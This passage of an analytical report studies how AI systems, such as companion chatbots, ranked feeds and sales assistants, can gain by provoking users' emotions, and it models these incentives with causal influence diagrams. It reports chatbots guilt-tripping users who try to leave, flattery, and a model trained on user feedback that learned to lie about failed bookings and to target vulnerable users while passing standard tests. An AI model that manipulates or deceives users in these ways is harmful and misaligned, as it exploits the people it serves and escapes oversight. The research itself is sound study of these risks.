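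Even anger that a persuader expresses about something else can backfire. In *On Different Sides* (2018), people read news messages in which politicians disagreed with a position either angrily or calmly. They found the angry politicians less likeable and less competent, and a second experiment with 1,005 people had the same result. People who already agreed with a politician thought anger was more appropriate than a calm message, while those who disagreed thought it was less appropriate. An assistant that could infer a customer's politics from her messages could express outrage only when she would probably find it appropriate.

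Anger at the persuader does not always reduce influence. *Harnessing Anger to Persuade* (2025) describes an anger appeal that unintentionally made opponents of its position angry at its source but also more willing to act. The researchers call this combination intriguing, but one experiment can't show how common it is.

### Why arousal is not enough

The table compares the three feelings. Its entries for arousal are rough classifications rather than measurements.

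| Feeling | Typical arousal | Typical valence | Judgment it changes | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattered | Low to moderate | Pleasant | How right or capable she is, and how far to trust the source | She notices that the praise is indiscriminate and stops believing it |
| Guilty | Low to moderate | Unpleasant | What she owes someone else | She feels accused or coerced and resents the sender |
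| Angry | High | Mostly unpleasant | Who is to blame, and whether she will prevail | She blames the persuader, or feels too confident to want protection |

Anger's valence is more complicated than the table shows. Lerner and Tiedens propose that anger feels unpleasant when people think back to its cause, but relatively pleasant when they think ahead to doing something about it.

Suppose an analyst gives the sales diagram one emotional variable, arousal $A$, and that 10 in 100 customers buy after the plain message and 13 in 100 after a flattering one. If the compliment pleases customers without arousing them, then $A_d = A$, where $d$ is the flattering wording. Giving customers the arousal that the compliment would have caused changes nothing, so $U_{A_d} = U$. The analyst correctly finds no incentive to influence arousal, but may wrongly conclude that the assistant gains nothing through customers'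 feelings. The three extra sales per 100 customers appear only as a direct effect of wording on purchases. The analyst would miss a quiet guilt appeal in the same way.

Adding valence would reveal the effect of the compliment, but would not distinguish guilt from mild sadness. For that, the variable must also record the kind of emotion. Anger needs a fourth component, its target. Suppose two messages make customers equally angry, one at burglars and the other at the shop. The first gains four sales per hundred customers and the second loses four. Kind, valence and arousal are the same in both cases, so an analyst who recorded only those and averaged over the two messages would conclude that anger has no effect on sales. The affective variable therefore needs at least four components:

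$$F = (\text{kind}, \text{valence}, \text{arousal}, \text{target}).$$

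## What AI systems have been observed to do

Most of the experiments on fear, guilt and anger used messages that people had written. Few studies answer both of the questions needed to show that an AI system gains by provoking emotion: whether the system produced output that provokes emotion, and whether that output increased whatever earns a reward for the system or its operator, such as clicks or time spent chatting.

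Emotional output has at least three possible origins. The operator may have designed it, for example by instructing a chatbot to act hurt when users leave. The model may be imitating human text, in which people often beg each other to stay. Or training may have rewarded it. A transcript can look the same in all three cases, so it may not show whether the system learned the behaviour through reward.

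### Goodbyes on companion apps

A companion app offers a chatbot that plays a friend or romantic partner. Karpas (*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, 2026) interviewed Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School who studies what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. He chose that moment because a user who says goodbye clearly wants to stop.

In 2025, De Freitas and colleagues audited six chatbot apps. They held 200 short conversations on each, said goodbye after four exchanges and recorded the reply. Two coders then looked for manipulation, such as implying that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. Flourish, an app for mental health and wellbeing, produced none.

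The audit therefore answers the first question, with two reservations. The researchers held all the conversations themselves, so the percentages may differ for people who have used an app for months. The most common tactic, a remark like "You're leaving already?", is also something a polite host might say.

### What a manipulative goodbye gains

To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies, imagined it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

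The table combines these results with the audit. Its last column is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go" hook | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
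| Demanding an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begging the user not to leave | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, and one of them, the hook, drew about 16 times as many messages. People received replies at random, so the replies caused the difference. An operator that profits from longer chats would therefore profit from using these replies.

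However, the comparison may exaggerate the effect of manipulation. The neutral reply ended the conversation, while in the hook the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, and people had to write back to hear it. A fairer comparison would give some participants an honest reason to reply, such as a question about whether to save the conversation.

#### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After leaving the chat, participants rated from memory how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when the reply arrived, and how eager they had been to continue for pleasure. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis on the ratings.

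Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on how many messages and words people wrote and how long they stayed. The researchers call the hook an appeal to the "fear of missing out", but they didn't measure fear. Anger explained part of the effect of all five manipulative replies on messages and words, but not on time, perhaps because angry people wrote a quick rebuke and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained no significant part of the effects. The guilt result may not extend to ordinary users, because participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier and may have felt they owed it little.

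A repeat test of the hook used 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population. The hook worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change enjoyment, so expecting to have fun was not why people stayed.

But the estimated effect through curiosity was small, at 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages and six or seven extra seconds. In the first experiment, the hook added 3.37 messages and 82 seconds in total. If its total effect was similar in the repeat, curiosity accounts for less than a tenth of it. Imprecise ratings may have lowered the estimate for curiosity, but other causes probably matter too.

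Politeness may be one reason people sent extra messages after a manipulative reply. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people had replied to a manipulative message. About 43% of these people replied politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. Nobody measured politeness as a mediator, so a causal diagram with only curiosity and anger as mediators would leave out a likely path.

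#### Costs to the operator

An operator that prolongs chats can lose customers. People who read the begging reply or the one that pretended to hold the user back were much more inclined to quit the app than those who read the neutral reply. They were also more inclined to criticise it to others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit.

The hook had none of these drawbacks, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. An operator who wanted both long chats and loyal users would therefore use the hook instead of begging. But these answers concern a single message in an imaginary app, and a hook that works once may annoy people if it is repeated.

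A search found no journal version of this research. The abstract for an August 2026 talk, in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds the finding that curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. This fits the table, where the most effective reply is also one of the least blatant.

Prolonging one conversation is also different from creating a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming.

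### Where the goodbyes come from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative goodbyes come from developers' instructions, from training or from something else. The large differences between apps suggest that operators' choices matter, and Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them. But the apps also differ in their characters. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some manipulative replies may have come from characters meant to be possessive.

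The table suggests that the apps had not learned these replies from message counts. If they had, the most effective replies should be the most common, but the two most common tactics were the two least effective in the experiment. Imitation of people would explain this, because people often tell a departing guest that they are leaving too soon and rarely end a visit with a cliffhanger. This evidence is weak, since long-term users may respond differently from people in a 15-minute experiment.

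Design by the operator is easier to establish in an app's interface than in its conversations. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five companion apps and found many game-like features and *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer users towards what benefits the company. Developers have to build such features on purpose, so a model's imitation of human text can't explain them.

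In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults, participants reported that their AI companions ended every turn with another question. When one participant left for school, his companion told him that it wanted to hear about his day that evening. The cause of this behavior is unclear. A developer might have asked for it, training might have rewarded it, or the model might have copied what an affectionate partner would write.

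*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has an AI judge search a chatbot's replies for "engagement hooks", which include cliffhangers, complaints about the user's absence, and assurances that the chatbot is always there. A complaint may make the user feel guilty, while an assurance may calm them, so a count of hooks measures attempts to keep the user engaged, not how strongly the chatbot affects their emotions.

### Anger in ranked feeds

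A social media feed can provoke emotion through the posts it shows, without generating any text. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited this ranking with 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and rated the emotions each tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves.

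The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.27). Among political tweets, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37. Readers also felt slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The increase in anger surprised Milli and colleagues, who had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry. They had reasoned that platforms test their rankings for whether users come back, and that pleasant feelings bring people back.

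The audit measured what readers felt, which most studies of AI systems do not. It also compared two feeds, which partly accounts for users' own choices, since someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in both. But participants rated about 20 tweets one after another instead of scrolling, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall.

Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's internal experiments, which found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Together, the two results show that the ranking increased both anger and use, but not that it increased use by making people angry. The algorithm may have kept people on Twitter by finding posts on topics they cared about, and some of those topics may also have made them angry. To separate these explanations, Twitter could have replaced the most enraging posts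 in some users' feeds with calmer posts on the same topics, then compared how long those users and others stayed.

Participants rated the political tweets the algorithm chose as 0.18 standard deviations less worth seeing than the newest political tweets, though they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. When the researchers ranked the same tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger fell, but so did the number of tweets from the other political side.

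Imitation is the easiest of the three possible origins to rule out here, because the algorithm writes no text. The operator, Twitter, chose to rank by engagement, but it didn't need to choose anger, because a system that predicts replies will rank angry posts higher if they get more replies. The sales assistant that picks the wording with the highest predicted chance of a sale works the same way. The ranking may also have a larger effect than the audit could detect, because people who learn that anger gets attention may write angrier posts, which then appear in both feeds.

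### Training on user approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward teaches a model to manipulate by training one and comparing it with the original. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down.

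They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users wanted to book a trip and the booking tool failed, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the dangers.
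- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

The original model had almost never done most of this, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Because reward was what changed, the experiment shows that reward can produce manipulation even in a model trained to avoid it. The model probably drew its wording from human text, so imitation can supply the phrases while reward determines which ones become common.

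In a further test of the therapy-style conversations, only users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. At that rate, a random sample of 50 conversations would include, on average, only one with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the change.

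The experiment's weak point is its simulated users, which Williams and colleagues gave a tendency to reward harmful replies. It therefore shows what a model may learn if such people exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is plausible and would be enough for a model to learn the harmful behavior. The experiment also can't show whether emotion mediates the effect, because it represents users' approval without measuring whether anyone felt flattered, relieved or afraid.

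A similar case occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days. OpenAI reported that the update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check. But it had made other changes at the same time, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user approval the way the experiment did.

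### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Real conversations can reveal behaviour that a short experiment would miss. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

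The researchers wrote definitions of 28 behaviours and had an AI model label every message. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they described the user or her ideas as hugely significant, for example by telling her an insight was worth billions. In 21.2%, they implied that they were conscious or had feelings.

The rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. A chatbot's claim to be conscious also predicted a longer conversation. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came.

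Romance may keep people chatting, but a user who wants a romantic conversation will both write romantic messages and stay longer, whatever the chatbot does. There are signs of this in the logs, where the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user did. Moore and colleagues state that their results are correlations and that other research is needed to show what causes harm.

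The sampling further limits the conclusions. The 19 people took part because something had gone wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so they can't estimate from this sample how common such harm is. Without a comparison with unharmed users, they also can't determine whether flattery caused the harm. If chatbots flattered everyone in 70% of their messages, the logs of harmed users would contain just as much flattery even if it were harmless.

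The logs also don't record what people felt. A label for "grand significance" describes the chatbot's words, which the user may have read with excitement, relief or boredom. The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 560 messages, the AI model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Finally, a longer conversation is a reward only if someone trains or designs the chatbot for it, and Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often deny optimising for time spent.

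The logs are still good evidence that these behaviours occur outside the laboratory, over thousands of messages and with people in crisis, and other researchers can test for them. *DelusionEval* (2026), a later evaluation of the same kinds of behaviour, argues that tests should use long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, which collections of ordinary chats don't include.

### Laboratory tests of manipulation

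Experiments with volunteers can measure both what a model writes and whether it changes people's minds. In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, for example, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third read one-sided information cards, and the rest discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the instructions also included using manipulative tactics, while in the other half they did not mention such tactics and prohibited deception.

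An AI judge searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt were the most common. So a model with a goal will sometimes try to provoke emotion to reach it, even without instructions to manipulate.

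The tactics did not clearly work. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition. But the version that used manipulative tactics more than three times as often did no better than the other. Since the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, this is fairly good evidence that the extra tactics added little. The comparison can't isolate the effect of emotion, because the instructions changed all eight tactics at once.

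Results also varied by topic. Instructions to manipulate did make the model better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements. The researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, so it is unclear whether emotional appeals were the reason.

People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position or act on it. Attacks on other groups and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings were associated with greater changes in belief. If appeals to fear and guilt actually make persuasion less effective, a system that learned from results would use them less than Gemini did.

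But the correlation could instead arise because the model turns to fear after someone keeps disagreeing, and such a person is unlikely to change her mind in any case. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. They could test whether fear helps or hurts by having the model add a frightening sentence at a fixed point in a randomly chosen half of the conversations.

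The model received no reward for persuading these participants, so it did not learn to use fear or guilt from the experiment. That tendency came either from human text or from rewards earlier in its training. A company that later rewarded the model for petition signatures or sales would have to test it again, because the training could make emotional appeals more common, make them rarer, or limit them to the people they work on.

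## Adding an affective variable to the diagram

The experiments on companion apps estimated how much of a manipulative goodbye's effect came from making users curious or angry. An analyst can similarly estimate how many sales the sales assistant gains by arousing customers' emotions. The example below uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Expected sales from two messages

The assistant sends each customer either a plain or an alarming message. Its reward is 1 if she buys the subscription and 0 if she doesn't. She is either calm or aroused, and she decides at once, before any arousal can fade. Arousal here always means alarm about burglary, so the kind of emotion and its target don't vary.

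| Message | Chance that she becomes aroused | Chance of buying if calm | Chance of buying if aroused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Alarming | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Arousal makes a customer 25 percentage points more likely to buy, whichever message she reads. But among customers in the same state of arousal, those who read the alarming text are 5 percentage points less likely to buy than those who read the plain text, perhaps because some readers find it pushy.

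To get the expected utility of each message, we weight the chances of buying by how many customers are calm and how many are aroused:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{plain}] = 0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.225$$

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{alarming}] = 0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.35$$

The alarming message sells 12.5 more subscriptions per hundred customers, so training on sales favours it.

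### The part that passes through arousal

To isolate the effect of arousal, we combine the text of one message with the arousal that the other would have caused. For example, if customers read the alarming text but only 10 in 100 became aroused, expected sales would be 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.175. The four combinations are:

| | Arousal as after the plain message | Arousal as after the alarming message |
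|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.225 | 0.400 |
| Alarming text | 0.175 | 0.350 |

Suppose the assistant starts with the plain message. Changing only the arousal raises expected sales from 0.225 to 0.400, so the indirect effect through arousal is +0.175. Changing only the text lowers them from 0.225 to 0.175, so the direct effect is −0.05. The total effect is their sum, +0.125, which is smaller than the gain through arousal because the text itself loses some sales.

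Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives general formulas for the two parts. If $a$ stands for each possible level of arousal, they are

$$\text{indirect} = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{plain}, a]\,\big(P(a \mid \text{alarming}) - P(a \mid \text{plain})\big),$$

$$\text{direct} = \sum_a \big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{alarming}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{plain}, a]\big)\,P(a \mid \text{plain}).$$

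These formulas assume that nothing outside the diagram, such as an anxious temperament, affects both a customer's arousal and her purchase.

The example also meets the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive. The only optimal policy is to send the alarming message, which yields 0.35. If customers read that message but had the arousal that the plain message causes, the same policy would yield 0.175. The assistant has the incentive because these two figures differ.

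The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here only because arousal has the same effect after either message. Suppose instead that 50 in 100 aroused readers of the alarming message buy, rather than 40. That message's expected sales rise to 0.43 per reader, which is 0.205 more than the plain message's. The indirect effect is still 0.175 and the direct effect is still −0.04, which leaves 0.07 unexplained. Those seven sales per hundred readers require both the alarming text and the extra arousal.

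The effect through arousal then depends on the starting message. Adding the extra arousal to the plain message gains 0.175, but removing it from the alarming message loses 0.245. The definition of the incentive starts from the optimal policy, so it uses the larger figure. Analysts who report an assistant's gain through arousal should therefore state which message they started from.

### The diagram with and without the node

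Without a node for arousal, the diagram is wording → purchase → reward. It still predicts sales correctly, so an analyst who only wants to know which wording the assistant will learn doesn't need the extra node.

The direct effect is +0.125 without the node and −0.05 with it. Both figures are correct, because Pearl defines a direct effect as influence that no other variable *in the model* mediates. But an analyst using the smaller diagram might wrongly conclude that customers find the alarming text more informative or convincing, when it sells worse than the plain text to people in the same state.

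The arousal node becomes useful when part of the system changes. Pearl imagines a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. A manufacturer who wants to eliminate the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work without them. Similarly, the shop might ask how well the alarming message would sell if it aroused no more people than the plain one. The answer, which can't be calculated from the smaller diagram, is 17.5 per hundred, five fewer than the plain message. An assistant trained to gain nothing from the extra arousal would therefore choose the plain wording.

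Removing the extra arousal doesn't calm everyone, because 10 in 100 customers become aroused even after the plain message, just as patients may have headaches that the drug didn't cause. If the shop could calm those customers too, the alarming text would produce 15 sales per 100 customers and the plain text 20.

The node also helps to predict what happens with different customers. If the alarming message arouses a fraction $q$ of them, its expected sales are

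$$0.15(1 - q) + 0.40q = 0.15 + 0.25q,$$

which exceeds 0.225 only when $q$ is above 0.3. In a district where people are used to burglary stories and only 20 in 100 become aroused, the alarming message sells 20 per hundred and the assistant does better with the plain one. This prediction assumes that arousal and the text affect purchases there as they do elsewhere.

Pearl cites a medical example with the same structure. Researchers suspected that a contraceptive pill caused blood clots, but pregnancy also promotes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancies. The pill's total effect on clotting therefore varies with how likely women are to become pregnant, while its direct biological effect should be similar everywhere.

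The assistant in the second district still has an instrumental control incentive on arousal, even though it sends the plain message. Plain text combined with the arousal that the alarming message causes there would sell 25 per hundred rather than 22.5. Finding the incentive therefore doesn't establish that the system provokes the emotion. The text of the available messages may lose more sales than the arousal adds, and a better-written alarming message could change that.

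### What the path test can detect

Now suppose that arousal has no effect on purchases. Whether calm or aroused, customers buy with probability 0.20 after the plain message and 0.15 after the alarming one. The alarming message still arouses 80 in 100 people, but their arousal doesn't increase sales. The assistant sends the plain message and has no incentive to arouse its readers, because the extra arousal would leave their probability of buying at 0.20.

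The graph hasn't changed, so it still admits the incentive. An analyst who knew the effect was zero could delete the arrow from arousal to purchase, but she would have learned that from data rather than from the graph. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphs can overestimate incentives in this way. But they cite Meek's proof that when a causal graph allows variables to depend on each other, they do so under almost all probability distributions, and they expect a similar result to hold for incentives.

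The sales example shows why that is plausible, and also why it offers little help. If arousal raises the chance of buying by $\beta$ after either message, the indirect effect is

$$(0.8 - 0.1) \times \beta = 0.7\beta.$$

This is zero only if $\beta$ is exactly zero, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Even if $\beta$ is only 0.001, the assistant gains seven sales per 10,000 customers, which meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive just as the original gain of 1,750 does. The presence of an incentive, even when an analyst establishes it with numbers, is therefore almost no evidence of how much it matters.

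A very small incentive may also have no effect on what the system learns. A shop would need to try each message on about 200 customers to have an 80% chance of detecting the original difference between 22.5% and 35% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about five million customers per message to detect an advantage of seven sales per 10,000 over a base rate of 20%. Learning systems don't run significance tests, but the same noise affects them. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that results about paths can't help compare the strength of different incentives.

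#### Too many positive results

The path test would also flag nearly any other human variable between message and purchase, such as the customer's trust in the shop, her curiosity, how carefully she reads, and whether she understands the price. Each depends on the wording and may affect whether she buys. An assistant that sells only by clearly explaining its product has an incentive to influence her understanding, and the test flags that just as it flags alarm.

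The test doesn't flag every variable. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a teaching example in which there can be incentives on class attendance and test results but not on student illness, because, as with the customer's budget, no path runs from the decision through illness to the reward. But the states that an analyst worries about are usually on such a path, since a message rarely sells anything without first changing something in the reader.

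When an analyst adds arousal to the diagram and the test flags it, she learns little, because the test only confirms that the arrows she drew from wording to arousal and from arousal to purchase connect. Evidence for the arrows has to come from elsewhere, such as the fraud experiment by Kircanski and colleagues for the arrow from arousal to purchase. Adding the node is mainly useful for defining the indirect effect through arousal, which the analyst can then try to estimate.

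#### Signs on the arrows

An analyst who lacks exact probabilities may still know whether one variable makes another more or less likely. In *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Wellman (2013) describes influence diagrams that have a sign on each arrow instead of a table of probabilities. A plus means the cause never makes the effect less likely, and a minus means the cause never makes the effect more likely, whatever the values of the effect's other causes.

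Signs along a path multiply as in ordinary arithmetic, so two pluses make a plus, and a plus and a minus make a minus. If parallel paths have the same sign, their combined effect has that sign too. If their signs differ, the overall sign is "?", because it depends on which path is stronger.

In the sales diagram, choosing the alarming message makes arousal more likely (+), and arousal makes a purchase more likely (+). The path through arousal is therefore positive, so the assistant gains by raising arousal rather than lowering it, which the path test alone can't show. But the direct arrow from wording to purchase is negative, so the overall sign is "?" and the analyst can't predict which message the assistant will choose. The next thing to measure is the relative size of the two paths.

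Signs can sometimes determine more than this. Wellman considers a doctor who must decide whether to order a risky test and whether to give a treatment with side effects. Without using any numbers, Wellman rules out five of the eight possible plans, such as ordering the test and then treating the patient whatever the result.

#### When beliefs cause the arousal

A more realistic diagram would also include the customer's estimate of the risk. Suppose the wording can frighten her through its tone as well as through that estimate, and that the estimate also affects her purchase in its own right. The paths are:

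- wording → estimate of the risk → purchase
- wording → estimate of the risk → arousal → purchase
- wording → arousal → purchase

An analyst might want to know how many sales come from the path that includes both the estimate and arousal. Pearl shows that this generally can't be calculated from data, even if the diagram is complete and nothing outside it interferes. The calculation requires the customer's estimate to have two values at once, which no experiment can arrange. Her estimate under the alarming message would have to determine her arousal, while her estimate under the plain message would have to affect her purchase directly.

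The same obstacle affects the total effect through arousal, because the customer's estimate of the risk depends on the wording and now influences both arousal and purchase. The analyst can still estimate the combined effect through beliefs and arousal, but she needs further assumptions about how people work to divide it between them. Modeling the customer in more detail can therefore make the quantity of interest harder to estimate.

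### Arousal as a moderator

In the example so far, arousal sells the product by a fixed amount. It may also change how much something else matters, such as the quality of the product. Suppose the shop sells both good and bad products, and that calm customers can tell them apart but aroused customers can't:

| Product | Chance of buying if calm | Chance of buying if aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.4 |
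| Bad | 0.1 | 0.4 |

This is a stronger version of the interaction described earlier between belief and arousal, because arousal here cancels the benefit of quality completely. Assume that the messages arouse 10 and 80 customers in 100, as before, and affect purchases in no other way. The expected sales are then:

| Product | Plain message | Alarming message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.42 | −0.07 |
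| Bad | 0.13 | 0.34 | +0.21 |

An assistant selling bad products gains from customers' emotional arousal, while one selling good products loses from it. Both have an instrumental control incentive on arousal, the first to alarm customers and the second to keep them calm, and the graph is the same for both.

Alarm also reduces the reward for improving a product. Replacing a bad product with a good one gains 36 sales per hundred customers when the assistant uses the plain message, but only 8 when it uses the alarming one.

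#### What the assistant can see

Averages can hide incentives of this kind. If three quarters of the shop's products are good, the overall sales rate is 0.75 × 0.49 + 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.40 with the plain message and 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.40 with the alarming one. An analyst who compared the two messages across the whole shop would find no difference in sales.

That conclusion is correct for an assistant that can't tell which product is good, because it gains nothing by changing arousal. Adding an arrow from product quality to the assistant's decision means that the assistant can observe quality, perhaps from returns and reviews. Its best policy is then to alarm people who are looking at bad products and keep the rest calm, which sells 0.75 × 0.49 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.4525. The incentive appears even though the customers and the messages haven't changed. A shop that tested an assistant before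 giving it access to reviews could therefore miss the behaviour.

The assistant may not need to observe quality directly. In *A directed acyclic graph for interactions*, Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues (2020) describe an imaginary case in which weight-loss surgery works better for people with one hair colour than another. Hair colour does not affect the result, but a gene affects both hair colour and how well the surgery works. In the shop, price could play the role of hair colour. If most bad products are cheap, an assistant that sees only prices could learn to alarm people who are looking at cheap products, so hiding the reviews from it would achieve little.

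#### Drawing an interaction

As with belief and arousal, the graph looks the same whether or not quality and arousal interact. Nilsson and colleagues suggest drawing a second diagram in which the final node is the *size of an effect*. For the shop, that node would be the effect of arousal on purchase, with an arrow from product quality to it. Attia, Holliday and Oldmeadow (2022) also offer a way to show such interactions in *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs*.

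Whether such an arrow belongs in the second diagram depends on how the analyst measures effects. In the first sales example, arousal adds 25 sales per hundred after either message, so she finds no interaction if she measures differences. She does find one if she measures ratios, because arousal multiplies sales by 2.25 after the plain message and by about 2.67 after the alarming one. Differences are the right measure here because an assistant with a fixed reward per sale gains in proportion to the number of extra sales.

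Signs don't solve the problem either. Arousal makes people more likely to buy bad products and less likely to buy good ones, so the arrow from arousal to purchase gets a "?". *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2012) proposes adding the sign that applies in the current circumstances. In its invented example, a training session makes fit people feel better and unfit people feel worse. When 40% of people are fit, training lowers the share who feel well from 51% to 39%, so the current sign is negative. In the shop, arousal increases total sales when fewer than 75% of the products are good and reduces them when more are, so the sign would have to be updated whenever the stock changed.

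#### Whether arousal really hides quality

The assumption that aroused people can't tell good products from bad ones remains untested. Kircanski and colleagues found that arousal increased people's intention to buy, but they used only misleading advertisements, so their result supports only the half of the table that covers bad products. To test the other half, researchers would need to add honest advertisements for good products and see whether arousal made people less willing to buy them.

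Another theory fits the same graph but suggests that arousal could have the opposite effect. Kircanski and colleagues describe a model in which arousal strengthens the processing of whatever is already salient or relevant to a person's goals. They suggest that in younger adults it may strengthen both a product's appeal and doubts about the advertisement. If the doubts grew more than the appeal, a frightened customer would be harder to sell a bad product to, and its seller would do better to keep her calm.

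### Gain to the seller and harm to the customer

Even when we know every probability, the calculation measures only what the assistant gains. Customers in two towns could react to the messages exactly as in the first example but face different risks of burglary. In one town, burglars break into 1 home in 20 each year, the alarm system stops most of them, and people had underestimated the danger. In the other, they break into 1 home in 2,000. The indirect effect through arousal is 0.175 in both towns, although the extra customers in the first probably made a sensible purchase and those in the second probably wasted their money.

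The analyst could add a node for how much the customer benefits, with an arrow from purchase. But the shop rewards the assistant for the sale, not the benefit, so the benefit would be a side effect, like her lost sleep, and the path test would not flag it. To judge whether the message wronged her, the analyst would have to ask how much alarm the facts about burglary in her town justified.

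## Separating warranted emotion from provoked emotion

A causal influence diagram contains nothing about how much fear the facts justify. Suppose a thief breaks into a woman's bank account and the bank's AI assistant tells her. She should be frightened, and the fear helps her, because it makes her drop what she is doing and freeze her card. If the assistant earns a reward whenever an alert leads a customer to freeze a card, the diagram contains this path:

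- alert → belief that a thief has broken in → fear → freezing the card → reward

The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on fear. The path and its probabilities would be the same if the assistant sent the alert to customers whose accounts were safe. Even if the analyst adds a node for whether a break-in occurred, with an arrow to the assistant's decision, fear still passes the path test.

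Any proposal for telling such cases apart should give sensible answers about three messages:

- The *plain alert* accurately reports that someone withdrew £900 in another city an hour ago, and explains how to freeze the card.
- The *false alert* has the same wording, but nobody has touched the account.
- The *inflammatory alert* reports the real withdrawal with a red screen, a siren and the words "A CRIMINAL HAS YOUR MONEY".

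### Standards for judging an emotion

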